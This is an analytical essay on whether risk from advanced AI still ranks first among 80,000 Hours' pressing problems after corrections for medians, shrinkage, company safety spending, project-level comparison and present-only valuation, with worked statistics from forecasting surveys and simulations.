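# Does AI Risk Still Rank First Among Causes After Methodological Corrections?

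## The ranking, its margin and the corrections proposed

Cause prioritisation compares broad problems, or causes, by how much good an extra person or dollar would do in each. It is practised mostly within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways of helping others. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, keeps one of the best-known rankings, a list of the world's most pressing problems. Risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have topped that list since 2016. They include people losing control of AI systems more capable than themselves, and a small group using such systems to seize power. Either could amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

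Some critics accept that AI risk is real but object to how it is measured. They argue that AI ranks first because the people ranking causes average over extreme estimates, take speculative numbers at face value, leave out what AI companies spend on safety, score the whole field instead of individual projects, and count people who may live in the far future. The critics propose a correction for each. Whether AI still ranks first after these corrections depends a good deal on the size of its original lead and on what produced it.

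### How the three factors combine

The most exact statement of the method is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly named Open Philanthropy, created the framework, and 80,000 Hours developed it with staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It has three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem. Solvability is the share of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve. Neglectedness reflects how few resources the problem gets now. Written as ratios, they multiply into the quantity of interest:

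$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

The percentages cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar. Suppose a disease causes the loss of 1 million years of healthy life annually, current spending on it is $100 million a year, and doubling that spending would remove 10% of the harm. Solving 1% of the problem would save 10,000 healthy years. A 1% increase in resources solves about 0.1% of the problem, and an extra $1 million is a 1% increase. Multiplying the three gives 1,000 healthy years for the extra $1 million, or $1,000 each. If current spending were only $10 million, an extra $1 million would be a 10% increase and each healthy year would cost $100.

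80,000 Hours scored the factors logarithmically because they range over many orders of magnitude. Every two points represent a factor of ten, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the factors. The disease in the example scores 8 for scale, 6 for neglectedness and 6 for solvability, for a total of 20. In the published conversion table, 20 points correspond to one extra worker saving 100 healthy years annually, which matches the arithmetic above if a worker costs $100,000.

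Neglectedness matters so much here because 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of resources produces about the same amount of progress. The value of one more dollar would then be inversely proportional to the dollars already going to the problem. The forum essay *against neglectedness* objects to the framework on this point, arguing that it gives neglectedness too much weight.

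### The published margins

In 2016, 80,000 Hours scored ten causes this way. According to Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference work, AI risk scored highest and health in the developing world lowest, with AI risk over a thousand times more promising. That margin (the ratio of one cause's estimated good per dollar to another's) corresponds to a gap of more than six points in score.

The surviving scores allow a rough reconstruction. Robert Wiblin, writing for 80,000 Hours in about 2017, gave AI risk 15 out of 16 for scale, based on a 1 to 10% chance of serious catastrophe within a century. He gave it 8 out of 12 for neglectedness, based on annual funding of $10 million, and 4 out of 8 for solvability, because he thought doubling the effort would cut the risk by around 1%. 80,000 Hours' *Global health* puts the damage from easily preventable diseases at 200 to 500 million years of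 healthy life a year, and current spending at about $300 billion. *Global health* gives no numerical scores, but these figures are enough to place the cause on the rubric if we assume the maximum score for solvability.

| Factor | AI risk, scores from about 2017 | Global health, reconstructed from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 | about 13 |
| Neglectedness | 8 | 0 |
| Solvability | 4 | at most 8 |
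| Total | 27 | at most about 21 |

The six-point gap is a factor of 1,000, in line with the 2016 claim. Most of it comes from neglectedness, which favours AI by a factor of 10,000. Scale favours AI by only another factor of 10, and solvability counts against it by up to a factor of 100. Even the factor of 10 for scale depends on an exchange rate that 80,000 Hours set by judgement, under which cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth as much as saving a billion healthy years of life every year. The framework article calls such trade-offs "extremely uncertain".

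80,000 Hours attributes AI's lead over factory farming to a different factor, scale. When OmariZi asked in *seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k* why AI ranked higher although the verbal ratings looked so alike, 80,000 Hours replied that the two causes score similarly on neglectedness and solvability. It put AI's scale at 100 to 1,000 times larger, mainly because AI might contribute to existential risk or have other very long-term effects. A correction to the value of the far future therefore mostly threatens AI's lead over factory farming, while a correction to spending figures mostly threatens its lead over global health.

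80,000 Hours never took the raw scores literally. Some implied that one problem was 10,000 times more effective to work on than another, but 80,000 Hours thought the real differences were smaller, partly because a very high score may just reflect a mistake. Its working rule was that a gap of four points or more (a hundredfold difference) gave reasonable confidence, while a gap of three points or fewer (about thirtyfold or less) was more like a close call.

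The current figure is smaller and openly a judgement. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, part of 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, calls work on AI risks "plausibly another 100 times more impactful" than work on one of the best global health interventions. According to a note, if the two problems were of similar scale, AI got 1% of the resources and returns were logarithmic, extra work on AI would be about 100 times more effective. Counting future generations would raise that number, while AI's lower solvability and regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme estimates to overshoot the truth) would lower it. The figure of 100 is an attempt to balance these factors. The note also gives a more concrete calculation. If 10,000 people together lowered the risk by 1%, saving at least 80 million lives, each would save 8,000. That is perhaps 20 times what a person could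 save by earning money and giving it to global health charities, and it is meant as a low estimate. Benjamin Todd published the same text in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* as an adaptation of a chapter of his own book, so these are largely one author's numbers.

They are also hard to reconcile with another published margin. The guide rates the best global health work at 100 times typical work on social issues in the United States, which would put AI at 10,000 times. Yet the FAQ that 80,000 Hours attaches to its list says work on the most pressing problems can be 100 to 1,000 times more valuable than work on familiar causes such as education in rich countries. The baselines differ, but if they are close, the FAQ implies that work on AI is one to ten times as valuable as the best global health work. A correction too small to eliminate a hundredfold lead might eliminate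 that one.

### How 80,000 Hours makes the list

In June 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* announced a single ranking, added AI-enabled power grabs near the top, and folded nuclear weapons into great power conflict. The 2026 guide describes loss of control of advanced AI systems, AI-enabled concentration of power, and engineered pandemics as "nearly tied" for first place, followed by great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change.

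80,000 Hours sets this order by judgment, not by formula. Arden, its website director at the time, explained the process in a forum reply. Staff and outside advisers give their personal rankings in surveys, which 80,000 Hours does not publish, and the team discusses them at length. One "point person" combines the input into a list, without a vote. Arden, who had that role, expected to have an outsized influence on the result and started from the previous list. By then 80,000 Hours had stopped publishing numerical scores, because its views were not actually based on the rough calculations behind them, which suggested false precision.

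People reached the ranking by judgement, so recalculating the old scores, for example with a lower probability of catastrophe, tests it only indirectly. The scores are still relevant, since Arden also said that the three-factor framework substantially drives 80,000 Hours' views. Agreement among the people surveyed is weaker evidence than it might look, because the organisation seeks out advisers who share its values, and its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, also created the framework and is a main source of advice.

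### The five corrections

The framework uses expected values, which average all possibilities weighted by probability, so a 10% chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as certainly solving a tenth of it. Some critics would use the median instead, the value that half the possibilities or respondents lie below. If nine forecasters put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the tenth puts it at 50%, the mean is 5.9% and the median is 1%, so the switch cuts the estimated scale of the problem almost sixfold.

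Shrinkage moves an estimate toward a prior, the distribution of values that seemed plausible before the estimate was made, and moves noisier estimates further. Estimates for AI safety rest on much weaker evidence than trials of malaria medicine provide, so shrinkage would lower them more. The 100-fold margin in the 2026 guide already partly allows for this, and shrinking it again at full strength would count the same doubt twice.

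AI developers fund their own safety research, and counting that money makes the field look less neglected. 80,000 Hours scores only direct effort, by groups consciously working on a problem, and accounts for everyone else's contribution by lowering the solvability score. Company safety teams arguably count as direct effort, in which case leaving them out is a mistake by the framework's own definition. But an analyst who raises the total must also revisit solvability, which depends on how much of the problem doubling the budget would solve. If an extra $10 million would remove 1% of the risk, it would do so whether the existing budget is counted as $10 million or $100 million. AI's lead shrinks tenfold only if the 1% was a guess about the effect of doubling the budget, whatever its size.

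**Specific projects.** This correction replaces a cause's overall score with estimates of what particular organisations or research programmes achieve per dollar. 80,000 Hours calls direct cost-effectiveness analysis sensible where the data exist, but it built its framework for fields such as original research and political advocacy, where data are mostly lacking. It also warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score higher than broad ones. For example, "combating malaria" looks better than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. A fair comparison therefore has to set good AI projects against good health projects.

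One proposed correction is to drop the longtermist scale, which measures a problem partly by its effects on people who might live in the far future. 80,000 Hours says it takes this longtermist perspective in practice. Present-only valuation instead counts only benefits to people alive today. The threat AI poses to them is still large, but it can then be compared with ordinary life-saving in the same units.

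The usual benchmark for that comparison is the cost of saving a life through charities recommended by GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates giving opportunities. GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023) estimates that a $3,000 donation could save one life in Nigeria by paying for seasonal malaria chemoprevention, which is preventive medicine given to children in the months when malaria spreads most. A monthly cycle costs $1.37 and a child receives 4.4 cycles on average, so $3,000 covers roughly 500 children. The 2025 forum post *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?* cites GiveWell's range for its top four charities as $3,500 to $5,500. Together, these figures put the benchmark at about $3,000 to $5,500 per life. To be 100 times as cost-effective, AI work would have to do as much good as saving a life for every $30 to $55. To be 10 times as cost-effective, it would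 have to do so for every $300 to $550. The benchmark slightly understates the good these charities do because, as GiveWell notes, malaria prevention also averts non-fatal infections and may raise children's later earnings.

Where the corrections are independent, they multiply. A hundredfold lead outlasts any single fivefold correction, and three of them together erase it.

### What it would mean for the ranking to survive

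A claim that the ranking "survives" correction can mean that AI risk still comes first by any margin, that it leads by at least tenfold, or that the next dollar should still go to it. The second is stricter than the first, though a tenfold lead is only two points on the old scale, which is a close call by 80,000 Hours' own rule. The third depends on what money can buy at present, so it can be false even if AI risk ranks first. In his profile, Wiblin put AI risk in the top tier of causes but also reported a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers for technical work. If returns diminish logarithmically, a hundredfold growth in AI safety funding would by itself eliminate a hundredfold lead, even if nobody's view of the danger changed.

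The answer also depends on which cause AI risk is compared with. Engineered pandemics are the closest rival. 80,000 Hours already has them nearly tied with the two AI problems, so a small correction that applies only to AI, such as one for company spending, could put them first. Counting only those alive today would help them less, because part of the case for pandemic work rests on future generations. Farmed animal welfare has cheap and visible successes. The 2026 guide credits one set of cage-free egg campaigns with sparing around 1 billion chickens from cramped cages for about $85 million, or under nine cents a bird. But the cause's rank depends on how much a chicken's suffering counts against a human life. Global health has the best evidence of the three but trails AI risk by the largest published margin.

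If its main assumptions about transformative AI, existential risk, future generations and uncertain bets were wrong, 80,000 Hours would expect AI to stand out less and factory farming and global health to rise in the ranking. If it also gave animals no moral weight, global health might come first. But if it set aside only future generations and animals, and still expected transformative AI as soon as 2030, AI and pandemics would plausibly stay on top because they endanger people alive today. These are informal judgements, and those about other causes are becoming dated because 80,000 Hours decided in April 2025 to concentrate on advanced AI and no longer actively investigates unrelated problems.

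## Means and medians in surveys and simulations of AI risk

Critics who want to replace the mean with the median may be proposing either of two things. They may want the median across people, such as the median of a hundred forecasters' estimates of the probability of catastrophe, which helps to decide whom to believe. Or they may want the median of a single person's uncertainty. Someone who thinks the risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 50% can treat that range as a distribution and act on its median instead of its mean. This is a rule for acting on beliefs one already has, and it needs a quite different defence.

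### Medians across forecasters

The most elaborate forecasting exercise on the subject is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. For months, AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually strong records of predicting geopolitical events) gave estimates and tried to persuade one another. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

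AI Impacts' 2023 survey drew responses from a much larger group, 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Their median probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%, and the mean was about 9%. Only 15% of those contacted responded, so the sample may lean toward people with strong views. Narayanan and Kapoor mention this criticism, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* attributes the survey's poor reputation among some readers to misunderstandings.

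Switching from the mean to the median in the researcher survey lowers the risk by a factor of 1.8, which would cut a hundredfold lead to about 55-fold. Switching from the tournament's AI experts to its superforecasters lowers the risk by a factor of 8, which would cut the same lead to about 13-fold. The choice of forecasters therefore matters more than the choice of average. It also affects 80,000 Hours' more concrete calculation, in which 10,000 people lower the risk by one percentage point and so save 8,000 lives each. If the whole risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate, it can't fall by a full point. Even if those people eliminated it, they would save an expected 30 million lives, or about 3,000 each.

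### What the newest forecasts add

Both sets of numbers are from before most of the recent progress in AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. Researchers greatly underestimated progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, the median guess was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though nobody has formally validated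 the result yet.

Another group of forecasters also tended to predict too little progress, but their errors were much smaller than the ones Todd describes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked their median forecasts for test scores at the end of 2025. The median for FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the outcome was 72.6%. The one large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low.

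It's not obvious how much an error about AI progress should change an estimate of extinction risk. A forecast for 2100 combines the chance that very capable AI arrives by then with the chance that it causes extinction if it does. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by assuming a 50% chance of arrival and a 0.76% chance of extinction after it. Becoming certain of arrival would only double the total, which would still be a quarter of the experts' median. Most of the disagreement would then have to be about what happens after such systems exist. Faster progress could also raise the chance of extinction after arrival, since it leaves less time to prepare, but we can't infer from the benchmark results by how much. Todd's comparison does undermine the practice of deferring to superforecasters on AI because of their record in other fields.

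Some of the newest expert opinion doesn't include probabilities. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Both suggest that concern is widespread among experts. But neither gives a probability to use in the ranking, since a person might favour slowing down whether they put the risk at 1% or 30%.

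AI systems may eventually produce better estimates. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but researchers still need to learn how their accuracy declines on unusual ones. Conditional questions (if one event happens, how likely is another?) also remain an open challenge, and models of AI catastrophe consist almost entirely of them.

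### A simulation of six linked steps

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by the health economist Alex Bates (2022), is the best-known attempt to replace the mean with a whole distribution. Bates entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that offered prizes for changing its views on AI. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) is invented, and gave 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its strategy.

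Bates started from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who broke the path to an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps that must all happen. Carlsmith gave each step a probability, conditional on the steps before it, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%. He later raised this to about 10%. Bates adapted the steps to the contest question, dropping the one about whether AI will be invented and adding one to exclude catastrophes that people cause on purpose. Then 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, three sites where AI risk is a common topic, gave a probability for each step.

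| Step, assuming AGI exists and all earlier steps have happened | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI systems | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems, which do what people intend, are much harder to build at first than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
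| The damage grows until AGI has permanently disempowered nearly everyone | 57.0% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All six multiplied together | 18.7% |

The 18.7% figure treats each average as exact. To account for the disagreement among respondents, Bates used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed for estimating the number of alien civilisations. For each of the six questions, a computer separately picks a respondent at random and takes their answer. It then multiplies the six answers to get the level of risk in one simulated world. Bates ran this simulation 5,000 times.

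About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean was 1.6%, less than a tenth of the original 18.7%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, and that people who think about AI risk had overestimated it because they reason badly about chains of uncertain probabilities.

The low-risk worlds come from multiplying the answers. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% bring the product down to 1.3%, and no later answer can raise it, since even multiplying by 100% leaves it unchanged. One very low answer is therefore enough to make a simulated world low-risk, while a high-risk world needs all six answers to be high. Bates found the same pattern among the 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert, and in an adjusted version of the estimates by Carlsmith and his reviewers, though in both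 cases only 35 to 40% of worlds had a risk below 3%. The pattern nearly disappeared when the answers to each question differed by no more than 1%, as expected if disagreement produces it.

### Why the mean does not fall

For a smaller example, suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and the true probability of each step is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The possible combinations give four equally likely worlds, with risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four risks are below 10% and the median is 9%, so we would probably be living in a fairly safe world. But the mean is still 25%, because the 81% risk in the fourth world raises the average.

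This holds for any number of steps and any spread of answers, as long as the draws are independent. For two steps with probabilities $X$ and $Y$, the mean of the product is

$$E[XY]=\sum_{x}\sum_{y}P(x)\,P(y)\,xy=\Big(\sum_{x}P(x)\,x\Big)\Big(\sum_{y}P(y)\,y\Big)=E[X]\,E[Y]$$

Uncertainty about the steps therefore spreads the risk across worlds without reducing its mean. A commenter on the essay pointed this out and asked for a check. Bates multiplied the arithmetic means of the answers to the six questions and got 9.74%. The arithmetic mean of the risk across the simulated worlds was 9.65%, and the small difference probably comes from missing answers and random sampling.

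Most of the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the kind of average used. The averages in the table are geometric means of odds. Each probability $p$ is converted to odds, $p/(1-p)$, the odds of all $n$ respondents are multiplied together, and the $n$th root of the product is converted back into a probability. This gives answers near 0% or 100% much more weight than an arithmetic mean does. For answers of 50%, 99% and 99.99%, the arithmetic mean is 83% and the geometric mean of odds is 99%. Most answers to the six questions were high, so the method raised the inputs, and their product was 18.7% instead of 9.74%. Most of the simulated risks were low, so the same method lowered the final figure from 9.65% to 1.6%. With arithmetic means for both the inputs and the final figure, there is almost no drop, from 9.74% to 9.65%.

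The independent draws cause a separate problem, because people who give a high probability for one step tend to give high probabilities for the others. One commenter imagined two respondents, Aida, who gives 10% for every step, and Bjorn, who gives 99%. Aida's overall risk is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so the mean of their actual views is 47%. If we mix their answers at random, each step averages 54.5% and the mean risk falls to 2.6%, although neither has changed their mind. In general, $E[XY]$ equals $E[X]\,E[Y]$ plus the covariance of $X$ and $Y$, so the mean is higher when answers are positively correlated than when they are independent.

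Bates also checked this by multiplying each real respondent's own six answers. The arithmetic mean was about 17.3% and the geometric mean of odds was 2.3%. Bates thought the difference tolerable when the uncertainty covers an order of magnitude or more, which is reasonable for the geometric mean. But the random mixing lowered the arithmetic mean by almost half, and a ranking by expected value would use the arithmetic mean. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, similarly warns that multiplying guessed probabilities can mislead when the uncertainties are linked.

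### Lives saved and the replies to Bates

Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and a programme would remove 1% of whatever risk of it exists. In a world with risk $r$, the programme saves an expected 80 million × $r$ lives, so the average over the worlds we might be in is 80 million times the mean of $r$. With the simulation's arithmetic mean of 9.65%, the programme saves an expected 7.7 million lives. Using 1.6% instead gives 1.3 million, which omits 6.4 million expected lives saved in the worlds where risk is high.

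Several commenters made this objection in terms of bets. One of them, who worked at the foundation behind the contest, described a game in which you flip two coins and win only if both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but you don't know which. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, for a mean of 25%. A bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose is worth $5 on average, so it is worth taking. If you used the geometric mean of odds, which gives about 9%, you would turn it down. Another commenter noted that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone add at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability, which is already more than 1.6%.

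Bates largely conceded this point, admitting to only a weak preference for the geometric mean and no principled reason for it. The replies presented the distribution as the real contribution. A house might have a 10% chance of fire each year overall, but a 50% chance if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and a 1% chance if someone else did. The 10% figure is then not much use for deciding what to do. The owner should find out who did the wiring, and then either replace it or stop worrying. Bates likewise recommended spending more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, and suggested that our ability to contain a misbehaving AI was the most informative thing to study.

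That is sound advice about research priorities, but it leaves the estimated scale of the problem where it was.

The spread could still lower the value of safety work through its effect on solvability. One commenter compared a 50% risk with an even chance of a 1% risk or a 99% risk. The mean is 50% in both cases. But if effort moves the risk along an S-shaped curve, it achieves most near the middle and little when the problem is nearly solved or nearly hopeless. On the standard logistic curve, a small amount of effort changes the risk $r$ in proportion to $r(1-r)$, which is 0.25 at a risk of 50% and 0.0099 at 1% or 99%. The same effort would do about 1/25 as much good at either extreme, a bigger reduction than any switch between averages produces here.

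Whether this applies depends on what the respondents disagree about. Suppose three-quarters of them think alignment is hopeless and a quarter think it's easy. They may disagree about a fixed fact of computer science, in which case safety work can't do much, or about whether the companies that build AGI will have competent safety teams, which safety work could change. The survey answers would be the same in both cases, so we can't use the simulation to determine which one we are in.

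Other commenters objected to the six steps themselves. People who are unsure tend to answer around 50%, and six answers of 50% multiply to 1.6%. If there were six independent routes to catastrophe, each sufficient on its own, six answers of 50% would give 98.4%. The commenter who raised this thought a survey built that way would mislead just as much in the other direction. Bates answered that Carlsmith's was the only model anyone had published with probabilities attached, and that people who believe in many routes to disaster should write down their own models. That request is fair, but a shortage of published alternatives isn't evidence that the six-step structure is correct.

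### The best case for medians

Taking the median across forecasters protects against bad answers, such as when someone misreads a question or writes 99% to make a point. The mean includes these errors. If nine forecasters say 1% and a tenth says 50%, the mean is 5.9%, which in effect gives the tenth forecaster a one in ten chance of being right. That may be far too high, but the median gives the outlier no weight at all. Anyone who allows even a 2% chance that the outlier is right should put the risk at about 2%, twice the median. Shrinkage discounts doubtful estimates by degrees, so it suits this kind of distrust better than a median does.

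Removing outliers can also raise the estimated risk. At a commenter's suggestion, Bates removed extreme answers, including the lowest tenth for each step, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%, because the headline figure had depended on a small number of very optimistic respondents.

The best argument for using the median of a person's own distribution is that it's reasonable not to spend money on small chances. Taken literally, this argument rules out too much. When the risk of a catastrophe is below 50%, the median outcome is no catastrophe, so someone who strictly followed medians would pay nothing to prevent one, and wouldn't buy fire insurance either. Applying the same rule to each child, they wouldn't fund malaria prevention, since it saves about one child in 500 and the median child would have survived anyway.

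The two cases differ in how often the gamble is repeated. A charity that treats millions of children can be nearly certain of saving some of them, while the world may go through the arrival of AGI only once, and most efforts to make it safer will probably make no difference. A donor who cares a lot about not wasting money can reasonably prefer malaria prevention for that reason. This risk aversion is a preference about gambles, so the donor can hold it while accepting that the mean risk is 10%. Risk aversion also applies mostly to the chance that a given project works, which can be tiny even when the risk of catastrophe is large. Bates didn't think even 1.6% was small enough to ignore, and expected most AI risk work that was cost-effective before the essay to remain so after it.

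### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimating the probability of extinction by AI, at least for public policy. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways, and that none of them works in this case. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and its governance. The remaining option is personal judgement, and they regard the reasons that tournament participants gave for their estimates as the same kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

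A good track record is also weak evidence that a forecaster estimates small risks accurately. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who knows it too but never goes below 1%. The second overstates every risk below 1%, some of them enormously. But if probabilities are spread evenly, only about one event in a hundred falls below 1%, and the penalty for saying 1% on those events is tiny. With a floor of $\epsilon$, telling the two forecasters apart takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and $1/\epsilon^6$ under the Brier score, another common measure. For a floor of 1%, that is roughly a hundred million forecasts or a trillion. The logarithmic rule also encourages forecasters to err on the high side, because giving 0% to something that then happens carries an infinite penalty.

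Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. They also suggest that scoring rules encourage forecasters who consider a wide range of values possible to report the mean of those values, though the median might be closer to what we ordinarily call a belief. If so, the tournament's medians are medians of individual forecasters' means.

The argument about track records is convincing, and it limits what we can conclude from Todd's comparison. Forecasts of benchmark scores resolve quickly and often, so they are good evidence of skill at predicting those scores, but they can't show whether someone who says 0.38% is better calibrated about extinction than someone who says 3%. The argument also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice that, if we trust any of these numbers, we should trust the forecasting experts over the AI experts. That advice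 rests on research in other fields, and the superforecasters have since done worse at predicting AI progress.

This argument weakens the case for a law more than it weakens a ranking of causes. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government must justify restricting what its citizens do, so they put the burden of proof on people with high estimates and deliberately set aside reasons why forecasts might be too low. They say forecasts may still be useful to private decision makers. A donor choosing between AI safety and malaria prevention isn't restricting anyone, so has no similar reason to consider only whether forecasts are too high. The donor also has to choose, and declining to use a probability amounts to acting as if it were too low to justify funding AI safety.

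Unreliable estimates do make it hard to say confidently how far AI risk leads other causes. The upper quartile of AI experts in the tournament and the lower quartile of superforecasters differ by at least a factor of 100, which is as large as the lead 80,000 Hours gives AI over global health. A donor who averages over that range will get a result determined mostly by the higher estimates. For example, equal weights on 12% and 0.12% give about 6%, and replacing the lower figure with zero would barely change the result. The ranking therefore depends less on the typical forecaster's estimate than on how much credence to give the most worried quarter of experts.

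## The theory of shrinking uncertain estimates toward a prior

Shrinkage, or moving noisy estimates toward a prior, is a standard statistical method. The best-known argument for using it in philanthropy is GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), by co-founder Holden Karnofsky. He objected to donors who estimate the good a charity does per dollar by multiplying several rough guesses, then treat the result as the expected value because it seems as likely to be too low as too high.

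Karnofsky gives the example of choosing between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and another with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, handles this problem by adding, in effect, ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66 stars. The same method would give the first restaurant 3.97 stars and the second 4.70. The number ten is a judgement call. Karnofsky believed that the site once used a larger number, and that reducing it let obscure beers overtake mainstream ones at the top of the list.

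A charity has no count of reviews, so Karnofsky compared how much charities really differ with how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics.

### The shrinkage formula

Suppose the true values of charities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. This is the prior. Our estimate $V$ of one charity equals its true value plus a random error, which is also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Once we have seen the estimate, our best guess $\hat{v}$ at the true value is

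$$\hat{v}=\alpha V+(1-\alpha)\mu,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the estimate, and the rest goes to the prior. If the error is as large as the prior's spread, $\alpha$ is 1/2 and the estimate moves halfway to the prior mean. If the error is twice as large, $\alpha$ is 1/5, and if it is ten times as large, $\alpha$ is about 1/100. The variance that remains after shrinkage is $w^2=\sigma^2s^2/(\sigma^2+s^2)$.

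Karnofsky used the formula against the argument that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best ones because the stakes make up for even the smallest chance of success. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of $X$ is so rough that its error is also $X$, the formula gives $X/(X^2+1)$, which is close to $1/X$ when $X$ is large. An estimate of 10 therefore shrinks to about 0.1 and an estimate of 1,000 to about 0.001, so a more extravagant claim counts for less. This also deals with Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens, with no evidence, to harm an unimaginable number of people if you refuse.

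Better evidence reduces the shrinkage. If ten independent estimates all come out at 10, each with an error of 10, their average shrinks only to 0.9, and the average of a hundred shrinks only to 5. Karnofsky therefore put the most trust in conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. But he didn't recommend putting numbers into the formula for real charities, because he thought hardly anyone could quantify the prior well enough.

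In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates need this adjustment, but pointed out that it is a way of calculating expected value correctly, not an objection to maximising it. A donor can therefore accept shrinkage without being risk averse.

### Picking the highest of many estimates

Ranking makes the problem worse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that we should expect the option with the highest estimate to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three programmes all have a true value of zero, and each estimate is unbiased with a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, because the highest estimate is usually one with a positive error. A 2007 correction changed some of the simulation results, but the expected shortfall was still smaller when the true values were further apart.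 Shrinkage is also the remedy for the curse, although Karnofsky didn't mention the curse directly, as Coverage Critic (2019) noted.

The curse doesn't always lead to a bad choice. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) stresses that the error is in how much good we expect from the chosen option. If every estimate is equally noisy and has the same prior, shrinkage lowers our expectations but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change when some estimates are much noisier than others, as they are when we compare AI safety with malaria prevention.

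*The best cause will disappoint you*, a post by the blogger titotal, simulates both situations with 30 charities. Their true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars, and the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50. Over 10,000 runs, the estimate for the top-ranked charity was typically about 50 lives (25%) too high. titotal then raised the standard deviation of the errors to 200 for half the charities, without changing their average true effect. A donor who followed the raw estimates picked one of these speculative charities 93% of the time, usually wrongly, and would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring the speculative charities. The formula multiplies the well-evidenced estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. A donor who used it chose a well-evidenced charity 90% of the time and saved more lives than under any of the simpler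 rules.

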